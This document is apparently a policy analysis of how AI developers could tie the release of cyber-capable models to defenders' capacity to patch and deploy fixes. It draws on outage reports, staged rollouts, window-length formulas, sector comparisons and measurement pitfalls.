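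The best evidence about the banks comes from Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, who blamed recent banking glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan is well placed to know about Bank of America, but the largest bank failure that week began at Chase, which didn't say whether a patch had introduced its bug. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that banking and NSA sources had told Congress much the same as Moynihan. An unnamed congressional official said organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could handle.

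Microsoft's upgrade and Apple's update could have contained security fixes, but neither company blamed one in its reported explanation. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government saw "zero" indication of a link between the outages. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026).

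Gioino (2026) reports in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that the cluster of outages may be mostly coincidence, according to the company that runs Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints about services. Downdetector usually records slightly more than one large US outage a week and recorded four in this one. If outages happened independently at an average of 1.1 a week, a week with four or more would still occur about once a year.

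Downdetector counted few outages in October, even though many organisations were urgently patching PHP from the 21st. If hurried patches regularly brought down large services, there should have been many outages late that month. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Downdetector can't identify what caused an outage or detect failures inside private networks such as the NSA's, and some organisations may not have patched until November.

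### Why testing limits safe speed

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows the risk of updating too many machines at once. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. The company sent a faulty configuration file to customers around the world without first trying it on a small group of them, and a bug in its automatic checker had let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

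The usual protection against a faulty update is a staged rollout, in which a vendor updates a few machines and watches for trouble before updating the rest. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million machines. If the company had started with 1% of them and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Staging takes time, though. Three stages of two days each would take six days, twice as long as CISA now gives federal agencies to fix the most urgent flaws. AI can write more tests and run them in parallel, but it can't speed up the appearance of faults that depend on how people use the system. When the NSA's network was recovering, for example, managers staggered staff arrivals because logins put the most strain on it. A test on a few machines would not have reproduced that strain.

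Small organisations find it harder to test updates because they have fewer machines. Suppose an update crashes one machine in a thousand. A vendor that tries it on 3,000 machines has a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, while a hospital that tries it on all forty of its workstations has a 4% chance. Since the hospital's own tests reveal little about rare faults, it has to rely on the vendor's tests or wait while other customers find the problems. Vendors could help by publishing the results of each stage, so that a hospital knows when waiting longer would not make the update much safer.

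### Containment when there is no patch

Defenders can often contain a flaw faster than they can repair it, but containment varies in quality. For Java4Shell, one setting switched off the faulty code completely. Defenders still had to find every copy of Java and change the setting, but they didn't have to install a new version. CrowdSec also had a rule for detecting attacks ready within 14 hours of the flaw's disclosure.

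Containment was weaker for PHP. PHP's developers suggested temporary changes but warned that they were not complete fixes. The internet services company Cloudflare was confident enough in its filtering rules to hold a public contest to bypass them, and according to Deniz somebody succeeded. Organisations that had postponed the patch because they trusted such a filter would have been vulnerable to anyone who knew the same method.

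AI may be able to contain intruders after they get in. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) built a two-layer defence system. Fixed rules respond immediately to familiar attacks, while a language model looks for patterns across machines and over time, and acts where the rules have failed. The researchers tested the system with seven kinds of attack on two working practice networks that included industrial equipment. In one attack, whose signs were too faint for the rules to detect, the full system protected all five targets, while the rules alone lost all five.

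The model could do this only because other software first condensed the security logs. When the researchers gave models the raw logs, even the best was 3.7 times too slow to keep up, and running it would have cost $37 million a year. With the condensed logs, the cost fell to roughly $2,000 a year. A hospital could afford that, but it would also need the sensors that produce the logs and someone to take over when the system reaches its limits.

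Boboila and colleagues think no automatic system can safely change the password of a network's main administrator account during an attack, because the password may be stored in many places that nobody has listed. If an intruder steals that password, the system can block the account instead, but the block disrupts legitimate work and has to stay in place until people remove the threat.

BlueSTAR's test attackers tried other routes when one failed, but they did not study the defence and change tactics to defeat it. Boboila and colleagues call attackers that adapt in this way an open problem. An attacker with a model as capable as the defender's could well do so, so it is risky to rely on automatic containment to justify releasing a model earlier.

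## How a release threshold could depend on defenders' capacity

If defenders can speed up some stages of repair within months, a developer could delay a release until they have done so. No developer's published policy works this way. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. The six weeks in that headline refer to a separate delay in training Anthropic's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that this delay was mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment.

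Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a few approved customers because of how it might be misused. Both the restriction and the reason for it concern the model or its users, so neither would change if hospitals started patching twice as fast or half as fast.

### A capability limit that moves

A rule could limit how capable a public model may be, and raise the limit as defenders get faster. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, supply most of the parts for such a rule, although their own limit doesn't move. They estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack as

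*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm each success does. They then multiply the result by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1. Vetted access counts as less, and open weights may count as more, because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into attack tools.

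Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies roughly $67 billion of added harm a year from public access. Faster repair should lower *P*. If faster repair halved the added harm from public access, the developer could double exposure to about 3% and admit more users.

That last step is an illustration that goes beyond what Anterola and colleagues propose. They also call their percentages illustrative, because they had to assume the success rates and exposure factors. The $1 billion comes from California and New York laws on catastrophic risk, and in California's law it refers to a single incident, not a year's total.

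Anterola and colleagues base their actual trigger on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed the attack even once, on a fixed computing budget and with the number of attempts chosen in advance. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but one success meets that requirement with the method they name. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed the attack in none of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, from April, completed it in six of ten. When capability jumps this far between models, a limit that moves gradually with repair speed may not change any decision.

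Commey criticizes capability thresholds more generally, arguing that two equally capable models may need different release policies if attackers can get a substitute for one sooner than for the other, or if defenders can deploy one faster.

### A variable window or a series of stages

The length of a defender-first window can depend more directly on capacity. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, the laboratory takes the defenders' patching and installation rates as given and chooses the length of the window, so measured rates could replace the estimates. But the laboratory has to commit to that length before it sees how the repairs go.

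Staged access avoids that commitment. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems, coverage of open-source components, and support for organisations that couldn't otherwise deploy fixes. Commey gives no numerical targets.

For example, a developer might give software makers access first, then admit device manufacturers and security providers once the software makers had fixed 80% of the serious flaws they had confirmed. General release would follow when 80% of the affected machines in critical sectors had the resulting updates. Each stage would also have to end by a set date. A fix to the image library in the X-ray viewer would count towards the final target only once the hospital's workstations were running it.

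| Design | What capacity changes | What the developer needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving capability limit | Which models the public can use | How much harm faster repair prevents | Capability rises in jumps |
| Variable window | How long only defenders have the model | How fast defenders deploy protection and attackers find substitutes | The developer fixes the length in advance |
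| Staged access | When the next group gets the model | Whether defenders have met the repair targets | Defenders may never meet them |

Staged access looks the most practical, because the developer can monitor repairs instead of forecasting them. Before starting, the developer should check whether waiting can work at all.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Suppose selected defenders get the model today and finish deploying protection at a constant rate of *m* a year, so they take 1/*m* years on average. Attackers get an adequate substitute at a constant rate of *s* a year, and the developer releases the model to everyone after *T* years. The window works if defenders finish before attackers get a substitute and before the release.

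The chance that defenders finish in a very short interval d*t* around time *t* is *me*<sup>−*mt*</sup>d*t*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is *e*<sup>−*st*</sup>. If the two are independent, the chance of both is *me*<sup>−(*m* + *s*)*t*</sup>d*t*. Adding this up over every moment from 0 to *T* gives

*m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*m* + *s*)*T*</sup>).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the developer never released the model. The second is the share of that chance that remains when the window lasts only *T*. The formula is Commey's Proposition 5 with different letters. Commey's example of a nearly useless window has *m* = 0.5, *s* = 4 and a window of one year. The formula gives an 11% chance of success, and even an endless window would give only one in nine, which is also about 11%.

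Commey uses the formula to judge a given window. A developer could also work backwards from a target. To have a chance *p* of success, it needs a window of

*T* = −ln(1 − *p*(*m* + *s*)/*m*) / (*m* + *s*).

The table uses an illustrative target of 60% and Commey's baseline value of 0.95 for *s*, at which attackers wait nearly 13 months on average.

| Deployment rate, *m* | Average time to deploy | Highest possible chance | Window needed for 60% |
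|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 month | 93% | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 3 months | 81% | 14 weeks |
| 2.5 (Commey's baseline) | 5 months | 72% | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 68% | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 61% | 19 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 51% | No window is long enough |

As capacity falls, the developer at first has a reason to wait longer, but once *m* drops below about 1.43, no wait is long enough. The developer then has to help defenders deploy faster, make substitutes harder for attackers to get, or accept a lower chance of success. It may still have good reason to restrict the model's most dangerous functions, since the formula leaves out opportunistic attackers who would never find a substitute on their own.

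In general, *m* must be more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *s*. Defenders must be more than one and a half times as fast as attackers to meet a 60% target, and more than four times as fast to meet an 80% target.

Nobody has measured *s*, but its value makes little difference to the window that fast defenders need. If attackers took six months on average instead of 13, defenders with an *m* of 12 would need a window of four and a half weeks instead of four. Defenders with an *m* of 2 would need nine months if attackers took 13 months, but no window would be long enough if attackers took six.

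Assuming constant rates can make the window too short or too long. Deployment usually takes several steps, so defenders finish very early less often than the formula implies. If the one-month average covers four equally long steps, the four-week window succeeds only 51% of the time. But attackers may have to wait for one particular open-weight model. If they were certain to have nothing until its release after six and a half months, defenders with an *m* of 2 would need only five and a half months to reach 60%.

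### What to measure at each stage

To estimate *m*, a developer needs to know how long it takes to get from access to working protection, but no public dataset records that whole period. Commey suggests that the security community collect data on the time to a validated patch, the share of maintainers covered and the speed of rollout. The table lists illustrative measures for the whole chain, next to figures that are easier to collect but likely to mislead.

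| Stage | Useful measure | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Checking reports | Reports accepted or rejected each week, compared with reports received | Share of reports that led to a fix |
| Writing patches | Share of confirmed serious flaws still unfixed after 30 and 90 days | Average time for the fixes already finished |
| Passing fixes on | Days from a library's fix to the product update that contains it | Date of the library's fix |
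| Installing | Share of affected machines still exposed after 7, 28 and 91 days | Median time for machines already patched |
| Verifying | Share of randomly chosen machines that are running the fixed code | Share where the installer reported success |
| Containing | Time to isolate a test intruder, and share of unpatchable machines shielded | Total of repaired and shielded flaws combined |

In May, Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. They had patched only 14% of the reported serious flaws by then, so the average presumably leaves out the flaws that take longest to patch. Using the two-week average would set the rate of patch writing at 26 a year, which is far too high if most of the other fixes take months.

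Combining figures for different defenders can also mislead. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and explained that businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depended on volunteers. A combined total of patched flaws would look good even if the volunteers' backlog were growing.

When installation is measured matters just as much. In Qualys's data on known exploited flaws, 35% of instances were still open after 28 days and 9% after 364. If installation happened at a constant rate, the 28-day figure would imply a rate of about 14 a year and the 364-day figure about 2.4. With the same 60% target, the first rate gives a window of less than four weeks and the second gives one of more than six months. The 28-day figure doesn't reflect the slowest machines, so a release rule should use the whole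 curve or at least a late point on it.

### The median sector or the weakest

Sectors differ even more than machines do. Suppose five equally important sectors have the hypothetical deployment rates below. The median rate is 4, so the model would be released after 14 weeks under a rule based on the median sector.

| Sector | Deployment rate, *m* | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | 12 | 90% |
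| Banks | 6 | 73% |
| Cloud companies | 4 | 60% |
| Water utilities | 2 | 38% |
| Hospitals | 1 | 21% |

The median rule looks successful even though hospitals have only a one-in-five chance. A rule based on the weakest sector would never allow release, because hospitals can't reach 60% however long the developer waits.

A better rule would set the window by the slowest critical sector that can still reach the target, which in this example is the water utilities, at nine months. Hospitals cannot reach it, so they would need a separate plan before release, such as shielding old machines, moving services to a supplier that patches quickly, or paying for extra staff. Without that requirement, a sector could become so slow that it no longer affected the release decision.

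Setting a threshold also requires deciding which sectors are critical. Ee and Kraprayoon put energy, water, transport and communications first, and would consider how long each service takes to recover. A well-protected electricity grid might be restored within hours, but a damaged water plant could take days. By that reasoning, hospitals belong on the list too, because patients can die before computer systems are restored.

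The same problem arises within a sector. If a hundred hospitals each deployed protection independently at a rate of 12 a year, each would have a 93% chance of finishing before attackers got a substitute, but the chance that all hundred would finish in time is only about 67%. The target should therefore be to protect a given share of machines or organisations, with special attention to the ones whose failure would do the most harm.

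### Gaming the measure

A capacity rule would give several parties a reason to distort the figures. A developer that wants an early release could make capacity look high by sending maintainers fewer or easier reports, which would shorten their queues. Its early-access partners might prefer capacity to look low, because they have an advantage over competitors while early access lasts. Relabelling can also shrink an official backlog, as happened when the National Vulnerability Database moved old records into its "Not Scheduled" category.

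The best defence is to settle the definitions before anyone sees the results and have outsiders check random samples. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the test conditions and the number of attempts in advance for the same reason. Publishing the counts at every stage would also help, because a relabelled backlog would show up in another category. Outsiders need the underlying records to check these counts, and Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic didn't release the raw data behind its May results.

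An organisation might also scan fewer machines so that it finds fewer open flaws. Counting every unscanned machine as unpatched would remove that incentive if auditors had a reliable inventory of the organisation's machines. Many of the slowest organisations don't have one, so auditors would have to build inventories for a sample of them.

### Late data

Nobody can know what share of machines is still exposed after 91 days until that time has passed, long after a four-week window would have closed. Anthropic calls disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do, because finders hold back the details at first. Verizon's 2026 report appeared about seven months after its data ended.

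A developer could set the first window from data on the previous model's release, then adjust it using the 7-day and 28-day figures. Regulators could also run drills, timing how long a sample of organisations takes to install a harmless update. They wouldn't have to wait for an emergency to measure this, though organisations that know about a drill may work faster than usual.

The rule also has to specify what happens if the data don't arrive. If the developer must wait for them, anyone who withholds data can block the release, but if it may release the model anyway, it has a reason not to collect any. One solution is to make the developer wait for data from its own partners, which it can require in exchange for access, and to set a deadline after which missing data from other organisations can't delay the release.

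### Whether waiting makes defenders slower

Arora, Telang and Xu argued that a disclosure deadline works partly because it forces a vendor to hurry. If an AI model's release date moved back whenever repair was slow, vendors could take longer to fix flaws.

The effect should be small for a single hospital, which can hardly change the figure for its whole sector and faces today's attackers in any case. A large software maker with early access is a more serious concern, because it could keep the model from its competitors for longer by making repairs slowly. The developer could respond by ending early access for partners that miss their targets without good reason.

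A latest release date would restore some pressure on everyone, and the window formula can help to set that date. With an *m* of 2 and an *s* of 0.95, a nine-month window gives a 60% chance of success and an 18-month window gives 67%. Doubling *m* to 4 while keeping the window at nine months would give 79%. More money and staff can therefore help slow defenders more than extra time. Ee and Kraprayoon point to UPGRADE, a US health research agency's programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospitals. A release rule could require such support to start when the window does.

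### Rival and open-weight releases

According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A nine-month window at one company would therefore probably outlast its lead over US rivals. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last. Attackers can already do some of the work with public models, as Lee showed by using GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into exploits.

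Because costs fall, as Toner points out, no rule that withholds a fixed level of hacking skill can be permanent. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming computer within a couple of years, whether or not defenders are ready.

The developer should review its decision when circumstances change. Commey lists four reasons for a review: new foreign model weights, much cheaper computing, evidence that users have removed the safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protection. A rival's release shouldn't automatically end the period of restricted access, because the rival's model is a substitute only for the tasks it can do adequately. A public model that finds flaws well might still be poor at breaking into a network without help. In that case the developer could release its own model's flaw-finding functions and continue to restrict the rest.

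Developers could also agree on a common minimum standard. Anterola and colleagues argue that this would reduce the pressure to match whichever company has the weakest safeguards. The standard would have little effect on open-weight developers abroad unless they or their governments joined.

### Who would measure and who would decide

A developer shouldn't do both alone, since it earns money from the release and may also profit from keeping access exclusive. But no outside body currently has the power to take over. Anterola and colleagues consider the shared limit they propose partly verifiable today but not enforceable. California's law, for example, penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a standard that several companies share.

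A US government order already provides for a review period before release, though it is voluntary and lasts at most 30 days. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities are the same ones*, the order originally allowed 90 days, the White House shortened this out of concern for competitiveness with China, and the government can't block a release. If selected defenders had the model for the full 30 days, which the order doesn't require, and *s* were 0.95, defenders with an *m* of 12 would have a 61% chance of finishing in time, and those with an *m* of 2 would have a 15% chance. With the original 90 days, the chances would be 89% and 35%.

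Johnson reports that Amodei has suggested new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause in training is warranted. The same body could also decide on releases, but it would need repair data from another source. One possibility is Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws that the White House announced in July, because it is meant to receive reports, check them and pass them to defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no repair times, and Aspen Digital found no public explanation of how Gold Eagle would validate patches or decide which come first. Gold Eagle would also have little data from other countries, where many users of the same software live.

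Governments also have their own interests. The Next Web cites reports that Anthropic engineers inside the National Security Agency are adapting Mythos for operations, possibly including attacks on foreign networks. An agency that breaks into networks can benefit when flaws stay unfixed and when few others have the model. The body that sets the repair targets and decides on release should therefore be independent of both the intelligence agencies and the developers, and it should publish the targets before the window opens.
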